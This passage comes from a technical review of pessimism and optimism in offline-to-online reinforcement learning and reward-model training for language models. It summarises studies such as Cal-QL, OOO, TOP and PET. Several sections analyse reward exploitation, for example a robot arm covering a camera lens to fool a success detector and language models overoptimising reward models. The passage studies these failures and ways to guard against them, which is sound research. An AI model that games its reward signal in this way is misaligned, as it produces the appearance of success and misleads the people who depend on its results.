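| Standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| One model against the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

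The simple standard deviation did best in every column. For the running robot, however, every penalty was less reliable on the misled policies, which are the most important ones to detect.

The successful penalties were sometimes low even far from the recorded data, which isn't necessarily a fault, because a model can predict well in a new situation. A model might correctly predict that a hard push will lay the door flat against the next cabinet, and the penalty would then be low enough for the arm to go there. But the prediction doesn't show whether that position counts as a success, which depends on the reward.

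### Recordings without reward labels

Most robot recordings have no reward labels, because adding them takes a person's time. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried the most pessimistic option and gave every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward, zero. They tested this on simulated walking, maze navigation and robot-arm tasks, some of which used camera images. They report that it often worked better than training a reward model on the labelled recordings and using it to label the rest.

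If a person labels a random tenth of the recordings and the rest get a reward of zero, the average reward for every action shrinks to about a tenth. The ranking of the actions stays the same, and the agent has ten times as much data about what its actions do as it would from the labeled recordings alone.

Scoring unlabelled attempts as zero can make the agent learn the worse action when some actions are labelled less often than others. Suppose the recordings contain 100 twisting pulls, of which a person labelled 20 and found 18 successes, and 20 straight pulls, all labelled, with 10 successes. Among labelled attempts, the twist succeeds 90% of the time and the straight pull 50%. Scoring the other 80 twists as zero lowers the twist's average to 0.18, while the straight pull's stays at 0.50, so the agent learns to pull straight.

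Yu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between reward bias from wrong labels and sampling error from too little data. Assigning zero reward to unlabelled attempts does little harm when most of them are poor, because zero is then nearly correct. It also suits long tasks, where the upper bound on sampling error grows with the square of the task's length but reward bias grows only in proportion to it. It is likely to hurt if the unlabelled set isn't much larger than the labelled one. Giving more weight to unlabelled steps with high conservative value estimates reduces the bias.

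Like the VICE loop, this method labels real successes as failures, but the number of wrong labels is fixed, whereas in VICE every new success by the arm adds another.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose something less drastic. They train an ensemble of reward models on the labelled data and give each unlabelled step the reward

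max(mean − k · standard deviation, 0).

If State A, the familiar view of the half-open door, has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.02, its reward with k = 2 is 0.26. If States B and C both have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25, their reward is 0, so the method treats the covered lens and the real success like a shut door. Where labelled data are scarce, all rewards fall to zero and the method becomes the same as Yu and colleagues'.

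The theory behind the method also explains why recording more attempts without labelling them won't teach the agent whether the door lying flat (State C) counts as open. Hu and colleagues show that the limit on the agent's loss has two parts. One comes from uncertainty about the dynamics and shrinks as labelled or unlabelled data is added. The other comes from uncertainty about the reward and depends only on the labelled data. Adding 99,000 unlabelled steps to 1,000 labelled ones of the same quality cuts the first part to a tenth and leaves the second unchanged.

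Hu and colleagues tested their rewards with an existing offline algorithm on walking, kitchen, maze and robot-arm tasks. They report significant improvements over both zero labels and learned rewards without a penalty. They attribute the weaker results of unpenalized rewards to overestimation, which undoes the offline algorithm's caution.

A designer may have demonstrations but no reward labels. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* handled this case with Xu and Denil's method for unlabelled states. The resulting agents consistently outperformed agents that copied recorded actions and were competitive with methods that received the true reward. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, trained reward models on either demonstrations or a person's labels for individual time steps. Although these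 models were imperfect, the simulated robot arm trained with them performed nearly as well as one trained on true rewards.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Offline agents can tolerate imperfect rewards for a reason that has little to do with the reward model. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards. These rewards were zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. On many datasets, agents trained on wrong rewards still did better than the policy that had produced the data, and a few did better than agents trained on the true reward.

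The simulated hopping robot shows how this happens. Its recordings stop when it falls, so if it falls at step 200, that attempt has no later data. A pessimistic agent treats anything unrecorded as bad, and it can remain in recorded situations for long only by staying upright. This gives it a reason to keep hopping even when the reward is zero everywhere. In these recordings, longer attempts also earn higher true returns.

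Li and colleagues call the effect a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm in effect maximizes the reward it receives subject to the constraint of staying within the recorded states and actions over the long run. If every policy that satisfies this constraint is good, the reward hardly matters. Offline learning can therefore succeed if either the reward is correct or the recordings have this helpful bias.

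Before training the hopping and walking robots on wrong rewards, the researchers removed the markers showing that a fall had ended the attempt. With the markers, an agent that loses reward at every step might have learned to fall, like the arm that hits a safety stop.

The effect disappeared when the recordings lacked the bias. Every recorded attempt by a simulated running robot lasted 1,000 steps, so staying within the data didn't favour good attempts. In most of these cases, agents trained with wrong rewards did no better than the recorded behaviour. The reward also mattered more when the recordings came from a varied mixture of policies, because there were many ways to stay within the data. The algorithm mattered too, as CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on every set of recordings for the walking robot.

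Fifteen robot-arm tasks are closer to the door example. For each task, the researchers recorded 10 attempts by a script that could do it and 100 by a noisy version of that script. Two of the more pessimistic algorithms generally matched or beat direct imitation, even with wrong rewards. But successful recordings carried an ending marker that led the algorithms to treat them as continuing forever, while unsuccessful ones timed out after 500 steps. The agents therefore still had information about the true outcome from the way each recording ended.

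For a false success, the result depends on whether it appears in the recordings:

- If no recording shows the gripper covering the lens, pessimism keeps the arm away from that view, however highly the detector scores it.
- If many recordings show it, the constraint doesn't rule it out. The detector's score then decides, and the arm may learn to cover the lens.

More varied recordings can thus make reward exploitation more likely, although they also contain better behaviour for the agent to learn. In state C, by contrast, the arm will avoid the position where the door lies flat if the recordings don't show it, even when the detector correctly scores it as a success.

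The survival instinct also complicates the evidence for learned rewards. A good policy doesn't show that the detector is accurate, since a reward of zero might have produced the same policy. Li and colleagues suggest training with the three wrong rewards as a control. They measure the bias of a set of recordings by

best possible return / (best possible return − lowest return under a wrong reward).

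If the best possible return is 100 and the worst control earns 90, the result is 10, and the return comes mostly from the recordings. If the worst control earns 20, the result is 1.25, and the return depends heavily on the reward. A developer who tests a success detector offline should run these controls, particularly when every recording shows competent behaviour.

### What happens when practice resumes

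Developers often train a policy offline and then let it practise, which is called fine-tuning. Nakamoto and colleagues found that the harm from pessimism can grow at first during fine-tuning, even though new attempts can correct old estimates. They trained a simulated arm offline to pick up and place an object using camera images, then let it practise. Four existing methods all started fine-tuning at about half of the maximum score. Three then improved slowly, while the fourth, CQL, lost much of what it had learned and spent many attempts recovering before it improved.

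The cause is that CQL's estimates are too low. Suppose the policy's usual action is worth 0.6, but CQL estimates it at 0.1. During practice the arm tries a clumsy action worth 0.3, and the new data raise that action's estimate to about 0.3. The clumsy action now looks three times as good as the usual one, so the policy switches to it. Performance recovers only after further practice raises the other estimates to realistic levels. In the researchers' measurements, performance recovered as the estimates rose to their true range.

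Here pessimism makes the arm explore by accident. It tries new actions because it has undervalued the old ones, not because the new ones are promising.

The remedy, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), changes one line of the CQL objective. In the term that pushes estimates down, it replaces Q with

max(Q, V),

where V is the return that the recorded behaviour actually earned from that state. Once an estimate falls below V, pushing it lower no longer reduces the objective, so the pushing stops. If the recorded behaviour is worth 0.5, the estimate for the usual action should settle at 0.5 or above, and a clumsy action worth 0.3 no longer looks attractive. V is simple to compute if the recordings include rewards, because it is the sum of the later rewards in the same attempt.

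Nakamoto and colleagues compared Cal-QL with other methods on 11 simulated tasks. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after fine-tuning. "CQL, then neutral" removes the pessimistic term when fine-tuning begins, and O3F chooses actions more optimistically during fine-tuning. The last row measures how far performance fell short of the maximum during fine-tuning, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

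| Task | CQL | CQL, then neutral | O3F | Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, varied recordings | 25 → 87 | 36 → 0 | 59 → 28 | 33 → 95 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 55 → 13 | 48 → 10 | 91 → 89 | 79 → 99 |
| Opening a door with a robot hand | 22 → 88 | 29 → 66 | 4 → 8 | 35 → 92 |
| Picking and placing from images | 50 → 97 | 42 → 41 | not tested | 49 → 99 |
| Average | 42 → 71 | 42 → 29 | 44 → 45 | 44 → 90 |
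| Average shortfall | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.22 |

Dropping pessimism as soon as practice began made results worse on average. This fits the diagnosis, since the estimates inherited from offline training were still too low. Adding optimism helped little. CQL itself recovered on most tasks, so its pessimism often only delayed learning, but on the pen task it ended far below where it started.

The kind of recording also mattered. In a medium-sized maze, the researchers recorded a scripted controller that always walked from the same start to the same goal. CQL's estimates were far too low, and its performance dropped at the start of fine-tuning and didn't recover. Cal-QL's performance didn't drop. With varied recordings of the same maze, the two methods did equally well. Narrow recordings may therefore protect an offline agent from a wrong reward but also make it harder to fine-tune later, although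 no single experiment has tested both effects.

Cal-QL's correction depends on accurate rewards. If V came from a success detector that scores the covered lens at 0.95, the recorded behaviour would seem better than it was, and the correction would keep the estimates at that inflated level. Calibration prevents the arm from mistaking a poor action for a good one, but it doesn't give the arm a reason to try State C, so something else has to lead it to new successes.

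### Is the scale of the estimates the whole explanation?

Later studies found similar difficulties with other algorithms. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) fine-tuned policies with IQL, an offline algorithm with no explicit penalty. Performance fell in most of the simulated walking and running tasks, which contradicts earlier reports of improvement, including Nakamoto and colleagues'. When the hopping robot's practice was extended to a million steps, its performance dropped sharply, recovered, and then passed its starting level, so a developer who stopped early would have concluded that practice was harmful.

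*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined 63 settings and sorted them by how well the pretrained policy performs compared with the recorded data. The study argues that this comparison predicts whether fine-tuning should do more to preserve the policy or the data, while still leaving the agent free to learn. It traces failures to estimates that diverge during fine-tuning and to rapidly growing errors on the old recordings. These problems differ from estimates that are merely too low, so restoring the estimates' scale may not always be enough.

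*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) goes further than Cal-QL by discarding the offline estimates. It trains only the policy on the recordings and starts a new critic, the network that estimates returns, when practice begins. The new critic's estimates rose quickly and were more accurate throughout fine-tuning than those of a reused offline critic, which stayed low. The algorithms in this study had no explicit penalty either. The reused critic's estimates may have stayed low because the recordings contain many poor attempts, whose low returns spread through the estimates during training, but the study assumed this cause without isolating it.

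A new critic's estimates start near zero, so it isn't neutral by default. The reward-shifting experiments suggest that an arm rewarded with log p might explore more after restarting with a new critic than one rewarded with p.

These fine-tuning results come from tasks where the agent receives the true reward during practice. If an arm resumed practice with only its detector, its detector score could recover from the initial drop without the arm getting any better at opening doors. Even with a well-calibrated critic, the arm would need a true label for State C to learn that the door was open. Some designs use two policies, an optimistic one to gather data and a more cautious one trained on that data.

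## Can an agent explore with one policy and act with another?

An exploration bonus can lead an agent to new successes, but an agent that is still collecting bonuses may neglect the task. Training two policies avoids this problem. An exploration policy uses the bonus to gather data, and a task policy then learns from the same data without the bonus. The exploration policy can therefore be optimistic and the task policy pessimistic. In simulation, this division has often produced much better policies, but it doesn't correct false rewards in the data, and one step in training the task policy can increase their influence.

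### Offline-to-Online-to-Offline learning

Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Pretraining for Online RL*, call their method Offline-to-Online-to-Offline learning, or OOO. It works as follows.

1. Train an exploration policy on any existing recordings. Its reward is the task reward plus a novelty bonus, which comes from random network distillation in most of the experiments.
2. Let this policy practise for a fixed number of steps and keep training it on the combined reward. Store every step with its task reward.
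3. When practice ends, train a new task policy from scratch on all the data, old and new. Use an offline algorithm and the task reward alone.
4. Deploy the task policy.

The third step takes more computing but no more robot practice, so it is worthwhile if practice time is scarcer. Monitored MBIE-EB, described earlier, also separates exploration from earning reward, but it sets aside whole episodes for exploration.

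The exploration policy doesn't have to be good at the task. Because the task policy is pessimistic, the data need to cover only one good route well, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains. However, nobody knows in advance which route that is.

### The wall and the apple

Mark and colleagues illustrate the idea with a point that moves around a flat area. It starts near (0, 0.5) and earns a reward of 1 for reaching an apple at (1, 0.15). A wall between the start and the apple runs from a height of 0.1 to 1.2. The shortest route over the wall is about 2.0 units long, and the shortest route under it is about 1.1. All 100 recorded attempts go over the wall.

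The agent first trains with the offline algorithm IQL, which learns only from actions in the data. When it practises without a bonus, it stays close to the recordings and keeps going over the wall. Since this route already reaches the apple, only a large bonus will draw the agent away from it. The bonus is roughly 5/√n, where n is the number of visits to a place, so it takes about 25 visits to fall to 1, the value of the apple.

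With this bonus, the agent explores much more of the area and sometimes reaches the apple by going under the wall. But it becomes worse at the task than the agent without a bonus, because unexplored places give more reward than the apple, so the best policy for the combined reward doesn't head for the apple.

None of the agent's attempts follows the best route, but a new policy trained on the same data, with the apple as its only reward, learns to take the short route under the wall. Offline learning can combine good sections of different attempts, so a few inefficient successes may be enough to learn from.

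### Results on robot tasks

Mark and colleagues tested OOO on three tasks with a simulated robot hand and three in a simulated kitchen, where an arm completes a series of chores. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher scores are better. The Cal-QL columns show results with an algorithm that keeps offline value estimates from falling too low.

| Task | IQL | OOO with IQL | Cal-QL | OOO with Cal-QL |
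|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an object with the hand | 23 | 61 | 11.7 | 25.6 |
| Opening a door with the hand | 84 | 94 | 87.2 | 90.8 |
| Turning a pen with the hand | 97 | 97 | 74 | 96.4 |
| Kitchen, "partial" recordings | 85 | 99 | 85 | 71.6 |
| Kitchen, "mixed" recordings | 63 | 85 | 70.5 | 69 |
| Kitchen, "complete" recordings | 48 | 70 | 65.3 | 96.5 |
| Average | 66.7 | 84.3 | 65.6 | 75.0 |

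OOO never lowered the score with IQL, but with Cal-QL it lowered the score on one kitchen task from 85 to 71.6 and reduced another slightly. The Cal-QL agents had only 250,000 steps of practice, compared with one million or four million for the IQL agents. With the usual amount of practice, OOO with Cal-QL reached almost 99% success in the kitchen environment, so the loss may be limited to short training runs. Mark and colleagues also acknowledge that the result can be sensitive to the retraining settings.

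OOO helped more when the recordings left out the goal. The researchers removed the data around the goal in two mazes, and cut off demonstrations of hammering before the hand picked up the hammer. OOO raised IQL's average score on these tasks from 44.3 to 114, on a scale where scores can exceed 100. In the harder maze, where a four-legged robot had to find the goal, plain IQL never succeeded and OOO scored 21.

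The last experiments used two locomotion tasks with rare rewards and no recordings. The standard algorithm never reached the goal. Adding a novelty bonus raised the average success rate to 27.5%, and OOO raised it to 73%. In some runs, the exploration policy failed to reach the goal but the retrained policy succeeded. Results varied widely between runs, especially on the four-legged robot task, where success rose from 18% with the novelty bonus to 48% with OOO, with a standard error of about 16 points on each figure.

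### Did removing the bonus make the difference?

Mark and colleagues tracked the bonus in two tasks and found that it never approached zero. In the four-legged robot's maze, it rose during training. An agent could in theory practise until the bonus fades, but in these tasks that would not have worked within a realistic amount of practice.

Retraining also gives the agent new networks, which might help by themselves if the old ones had overfit to early data. To test this, the researchers trained a new policy on the same data but left the bonus in the reward. It did much worse than OOO, so most of the gain came from removing the bonus. New networks still helped in the maze, where a task policy trained from scratch did much better than one that started from an earlier task policy's networks.

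They then replaced IQL in the retraining step with TD3, a standard algorithm. TD3 takes the lower of two value estimates, a mild form of pessimism that suits continued practice, but it has no safeguard for learning from fixed data. Its estimates grew out of control, and it failed to learn a useful policy in either of two tasks. Yarats and colleagues (2022) had suggested that ordinary algorithms can do without pessimism if the data are varied enough, but the exploration data in these two tasks evidently weren't varied enough.

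*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, 2026) describes an alternative to pessimistic value estimates. Lin trains a policy only to imitate the recorded behaviour, samples several actions from it, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This worked well even with simple Q-learning estimates, so a task policy may be able to stay close to its data without artificially lowered value estimates.

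### What would a faulty detector do?

All of these experiments used true task rewards. If the rewards had come from a success detector, the task policy would have learned from the detector's mistakes, and OOO's method of handling rare rewards could have magnified those mistakes.

When successes are rare, OOO draws a share α of its training samples from the steps that earned a reward of 1, and the rest from all the data. This makes sense when the rewards are true, and Mark and colleagues found that it can produce a better task policy. But suppose a robot arm has stored 10,000 steps and the detector has marked 100 of them as successes, of which 80 are false. The false successes make up 0.8% of the data. If half of the training samples come from the marked steps, their share of the samples is

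0.5 · 80/100 + 0.5 · 80/10,000 = 40.4%.

Only about 10% of samples show a real success. A batch of 256 would have about 26 of these and about 103 false successes.

Rebalancing can also turn occasional errors into apparently reliable rewards. Suppose the 80 false successes all come from the covered-lens view, which the arm recorded 400 times. The detector wrongly accepted that view 20% of the time, so its average reward should be 0.20. With half the samples drawn from marked steps, each marked step is 101 times as likely to appear as an unmarked one. The average reward for the view in the training samples is then

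(80 · 101) / (80 · 101 + 320) = 0.96.

To the task policy, covering the lens looks almost as good as opening the door.

Pessimism offers little protection here because the exploration policy has already made this view familiar. If the exploration policy also receives the detector's score, it will tend to return to such views, so the data may contain many of the detector's worst errors.

A missed success is easier to repair. If the bonus leads the arm to State C, where the door lies flat against the next cabinet, the data include that visit even if the detector scores it as a failure. If someone later corrects the label, retraining can use the success without new practice.

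### Checking the rewards before retraining

OOO trains the task policy last, so a developer can recalculate every reward before training it. *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of a cart that balances a pole, supports the idea that old data can be reused with a new reward. If the data covered enough situations, the researchers could change the reward, even to one for a completely different task, and train a new policy offline.

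The simplest correction is to rescore all the data with the latest detector. In the VICE loop, an early detector might score the covered lens 0.95 and a later detector might score it 0.05, so using the stored scores would bring back an error that training had fixed. But the later detector has also learned to treat every visit to State C as a failure, so rescoring may also remove real successes.

A held-out detector, one not used to train the exploration policy, avoids part of this problem because the policy had no chance to learn to seek out its errors. It helps only if its mistakes differ from the first detector's. Suppose it accepts 90% of real successes and 10% of failures, regardless of the first detector's output, and that all 9,900 unmarked steps are failures. The table compares the results of different checks when half the samples again come from marked steps.

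| Check before retraining | Real successes marked | False successes marked | False successes among training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 40% |
| Held-out detector checks the 100 marked steps | 18 | 8 | 15% |
| Held-out detector rescores all 10,000 steps | 18 | 998 | 54% |
| Person correctly judges the 100 marked steps | 20 | 0 | 0% |

Rescoring all the data makes matters worse in this example, because even a modest error rate produces many false successes among 9,900 failures. Requiring both detectors to agree works better, but it can't recover a success that the first detector missed. Rescoring all the data is worthwhile only if the held-out detector rarely labels a failure as a success.

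A person could judge the 100 marked images in about eight minutes at five seconds each. To look for missed successes, they could also examine a few unmarked images that the random-network error flags as unusual. A developer who can't arrange any check could at least lower α, which reduces the share of false successes almost proportionally.

The developer must also decide when to stop retraining and which policy to keep. *NFQ2.0* identifies this as the harder problem, because the data alone did not show which policy was best. Choosing the policy with the highest detector score would favour reward exploitation, so a few test attempts with known true outcomes are more useful than another round of scoring.

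### Keeping the two policies close together

Other methods combine optimism and pessimism without a separate retraining stage. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) addresses what it calls pessimistic underexploration. Many algorithms train two value networks and use the lower estimate to avoid overestimating returns. If that estimate has a false peak, the policy concentrates its actions there and stops trying the ones that would expose the error.

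Suppose both networks value a gentle pull at 0.5, while one values a hard pull at 0.4 and the other at 0.8. The lower estimate for the hard pull is 0.4, so a pessimistic arm keeps pulling gently. Optimistic actor-critic instead explores with an upper estimate,

mean + β · half the difference between the networks.

With β = 2, the hard pull scores 0.6 + 2 · 0.2 = 1.0, so the arm tries pulling harder. The policy it will deploy still trains on the lower estimates.

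Ciosek and colleagues keep the exploration policy close to the deployed one by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them to a constant δ. If an action is a single number with a normal distribution, the exploration policy shifts its average by √(2δ) standard deviations in the direction that raises the upper estimate. With δ = 0.02, that is a fifth of a standard deviation. The uncertainty helps determine the direction of the shift but not its size. The limit keeps learning stable and makes disastrous actions less likely, but it suits small improvements to a pull better than a search for a different way to open the door.

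### Choosing the degree of optimism during training

The best degree of optimism may vary between tasks. In *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) trained an optimistic and a pessimistic version of the same algorithm on two simulated robots. The optimistic version did better than the pessimistic one with the running robot but worse with the hopping one.

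TOP, the method from Moskovitz and colleagues, chooses between a pessimistic and an optimistic setting before each episode. The pessimistic setting averages the estimates of two value networks and lowers the result more when the networks disagree more. The optimistic setting uses the average unchanged. Moskovitz and colleagues call this average optimistic, even though it includes no bonus for uncertainty, because learned values tend to be too high.

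After each episode, TOP compares the total reward with that of the previous episode and updates the weight of the setting it used:

new weight = old weight + η · (change in reward) / (probability of that setting),

where η controls how quickly it adapts. The probability of each setting is proportional to the exponential of its weight. If the two start out equally likely, η is 0.1 and the reward rises by 1, the weight increases by 0.2 and the probability from 50% to 55%.

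The table shows average rewards over ten runs. The third column gives results for an agent that uses TOP's value networks, which predict a range of returns, but does not choose settings the way TOP does.

| Robot | TD3 | Optimistic actor-critic | TOP's networks only | TOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 9,566 | 11,723 | 11,170 | 13,144 |
| Hopping | 3,390 | 2,896 | 3,392 | 3,688 |
| Four-legged | 4,242 | 4,761 | 5,642 | 6,336 |
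| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,349 | 5,003 | 5,899 |

TOP had the highest average on all four robots and matched the better fixed setting for both the running and the hopping robot. On the four-legged robot, TOP became more pessimistic until about halfway through training and then more optimistic, which no fixed setting could do.

Later papers identified weaknesses in TOP. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objects that TOP gets only one piece of feedback per episode, and reports that this kind of selection failed to choose the moderate pessimism that suited two walking tasks. It also reports that an immediate rise in reward poorly predicted how well the agent would learn overall. *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) notes that TOP uses the same degree of optimism for its value estimates and its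 policy, and proposes setting the two separately.

With a success detector, TOP's feedback would be the change in the detector's score. If the arm covers the lens and raises the score from 0.1 to 0.95, TOP will favour whichever setting was in use at the time. Once the arm covers the lens in every episode, the score stops changing, so TOP gets no feedback that favours switching to another setting.

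### A set of policies from bold to cautious

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) delays the choice even further. Its method, HiP3, uses recordings to learn a model of the world and the rewards in it, then trains a set of policies inside that model. Some are trained mainly to reach high predicted reward, others to reach situations where the model is certain. When practice begins, a selector picks one policy at every step, based on the current state and the rewards each policy has earned so far. HiP3 then updates only the policy it used.

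The researchers call the policy with the highest predicted reward the most optimistic, though it is chosen on the model's estimate alone, with no bonus for uncertainty. In an initial experiment, this policy did best when the task had changed since the recordings were made, and the most cautious policy did best when it had not. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) adds that an agent with only a few attempts left should rely on its recordings, while one with many has time to benefit from exploring.

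HiP3 scored 77.3 on average over 12 combinations of robot and recordings, in versions with altered gravity, friction, noise and rewards. Cal-QL scored 44.3, and an agent that learned the task from scratch scored 59.4. A version of HiP3 with a single policy did worse in all 12 cases. The selector chose its most-used policy for only 42% of steps on average, so it did use the others.

HiP3 gets some extra information by trying its policies on the new task before practice to choose the best candidates. In four of the tasks, estimating the policies' quality from recordings instead lowered the average only from 82.1 to 78.4. Performance still dropped at the start of practice, as it did with earlier methods, and the researchers warn that a badly wrong model could make a policy seem more cautious or more promising than it is. True rewards during practice can reveal such a mistake, but a detector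 that shares the reward model's errors would miss it.

### Optimistic labels for old recordings

An agent can also direct its optimism at places it has seen only in old recordings. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data*, start with recordings that have no reward labels. As the agent practises, it trains a reward model on the true rewards it receives, and gives each recorded step the label

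predicted reward + random-network error.

Training therefore leads the agent towards recorded places that it hasn't yet visited itself. Once it visits one, the error falls and the label moves towards the true reward. Unlike an ordinary bonus, which rewards the agent for places it has already reached, these labels can lead it far beyond those places.

Yu and colleagues gave unlabelled recordings the lowest possible reward. That can be sensible for an agent with no further practice, because it has no way to check an optimistic label. Optimistic labels worked better for Li and colleagues' agent, which can check them through further practice. On mazes, robot-hand tasks and robot-arm tasks with camera images, their method was the only one they tested that largely matched an agent with true labels for all the recordings. The gap was wider on the image tasks.

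The method depends on what the recordings contain. When all the data near the goal of a maze was removed, the agent never succeeded, because no optimistic label led it there. Adding an ordinary novelty bonus during practice solved this. When every recorded movement towards the goal was removed but the places were kept, the agent still learned the task, while the agent with true labels failed. The agent could evidently learn where to explore from recordings that didn't show how to get there.

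The reward model was a weak point even when trained on true rewards. In one robot-hand task, it overfitted to the agent's recent experience, and the researchers had to reset it periodically.

If a success detector replaced the true reward, an old recording of State C would still attract the arm. But under the VICE rule, the recording's label would fall after the visit unless a person confirmed that the door was open.

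## Does the same conflict arise when language models learn from judges and verifiers?

The same conflict arises for language models. The state is a written answer to a prompt, and the policy is the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. A reward model scores answers, and developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. A verifier marks an answer right or wrong, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running a program against tests. A judge is a language model that gives the same kind of verdict. Judges are learned success detectors, and rule-based verifiers serve the same purpose without being trained.

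Two differences from robotics affect how well optimism and pessimism work. A pretrained language model already answers many questions correctly, while an untrained robot arm hardly ever opens the door. In mathematics and programming, a verifier can easily determine the true outcome of most attempts.

### Penalties for disagreement

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which requires no further training of the language model. The language model generates N answers, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. A larger N raises the chance of including a good answer, but also the chance of including one that the reward model overrates. Beyond some N, the true quality of the selected answer often falls while its score keeps rising.

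Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two pessimistic remedies with an ensemble of five reward models. One used the lowest of the five scores. The other used

mean − λ · variance,

which at their preferred λ of 0.5 equals the first two terms of the pessimistic closed form with β = 1. A much larger reward model stood in for human preferences, so they could measure how good the chosen answers really were. In some experiments they also flipped a quarter of the training labels, because people often disagree about which answer is better.

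True quality did not fall under either penalty as N, the number of answers to choose from, grew to 12,500. It did fall under a plain average of the five scores when the labels were noisy. All three methods still ended with higher true quality than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, so part of the gain came from using five models rather than from pessimism.

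Training a policy on the reward was harder. Both penalties reduced the decline in quality but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. With a single reward model, the drift penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

### Random network distillation as a penalty

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapted random network distillation, originally an exploration bonus, to penalise unusual answers.

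1. Freeze the reward model and use the numbers in one of its hidden layers as the target.
2. Sample the language model's answers to a set of training questions, and train a second network to predict the target numbers for them.
3. For a new answer, measure the squared prediction error, which is usually larger for unfamiliar answers.
4. Subtract λ times this error from the reward model's score, and choose the answer with the highest result.

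Unlike the exploration bonus, the penalty for an unusual answer never fades, because the predictor doesn't train again.

The researchers tested the method on a small Llama model with up to 512 answers per question. They trained the predictor only on school mathematics. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Basis for choosing | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Mixed reasoning |
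|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On school mathematics, the combined score was 9.6 points more accurate than the reward model at N = 512, though its accuracy was still 1.5 points below its peak. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. This makes sense for a pretrained model, because its typical answers are often better than its unusual ones. The same rule would work poorly for an untrained robot arm learning to open a door, because the door is shut in the arm's most typical state.

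The penalty partly detects unfamiliar formatting. In one example, a long, wrong solution had the highest reward among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues think this was probably because it didn't follow the required format. A correct answer in an unusual format could be moved down in the same way, like State C, the open door that matches no photograph. Choosing typical answers also can't help much when those answers are wrong, and on the harder mathematics at least 86% of the chosen answers were wrong.

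When the researchers used a random network as the prediction target, as in the original method, instead of the reward model's hidden layer, accuracy at N = 512 fell from 81.0% to 74.9% at the same penalty weight. A more accurate predictor didn't help either, because it also predicted the targets for unusual answers well and so failed to flag them.

They also analyze a simplified case in which the true reward is a linear function of an answer's features. They prove that, under strong conditions, the cautious choice beats the ordinary one by an expected margin that grows at least as fast as √(log N), and that the cautious choice's shortfall from the best available answer becomes negligible relative to that answer's expected reward. The largest of N draws from a normal distribution also grows like √(log N), so if rewards are normal, the share of the possible reward that ordinary best-of-N sampling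 misses does not shrink to zero as N grows.

### When pessimism excludes good policies

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PET, a method that builds pessimism into the reward model itself. PET starts with an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps.

1. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, 64 in the main experiments, and the reward model picks its favourite.
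2. Training lowers the favourite's score relative to an answer from a reference policy, while still requiring the reward model to predict the human choices in the data.

The VICE loop also lowers the score of whatever the policy produces. But in PET, the human choices limit how far a score can fall, at least for answers similar to the ones people compared.

The researchers then trained summary-writing policies with and without a drift penalty. A larger language model judged how often each policy's summary was better than a human one. The last column shows how far each policy moved from the reference policy.

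| Reward model | Drift penalty | Win rate | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With no protection, reward exploitation ruined the policy. Either protection alone gave a win rate of about 40%, and using both lowered it to 36%. Xu and colleagues warn that too much pessimism underestimates good policies and excludes them from the search. A drift penalty would have excluded the best policy here, which is much further from the reference than the penalty would allow. However, that policy beat the conventional method by only 0.6 points, so the table is better evidence that the drift penalty is unnecessary than that removing it improves summaries. The gain was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where PET scored 98.3 and the conventional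 method 91.8.

PET's guarantee has the same limit as that of pessimistic offline learning for robots. It ensures a result comparable to that of any policy of the same type that the recorded comparisons cover well, but it doesn't extend to policies they cover poorly.

### The same objective with the opposite sign

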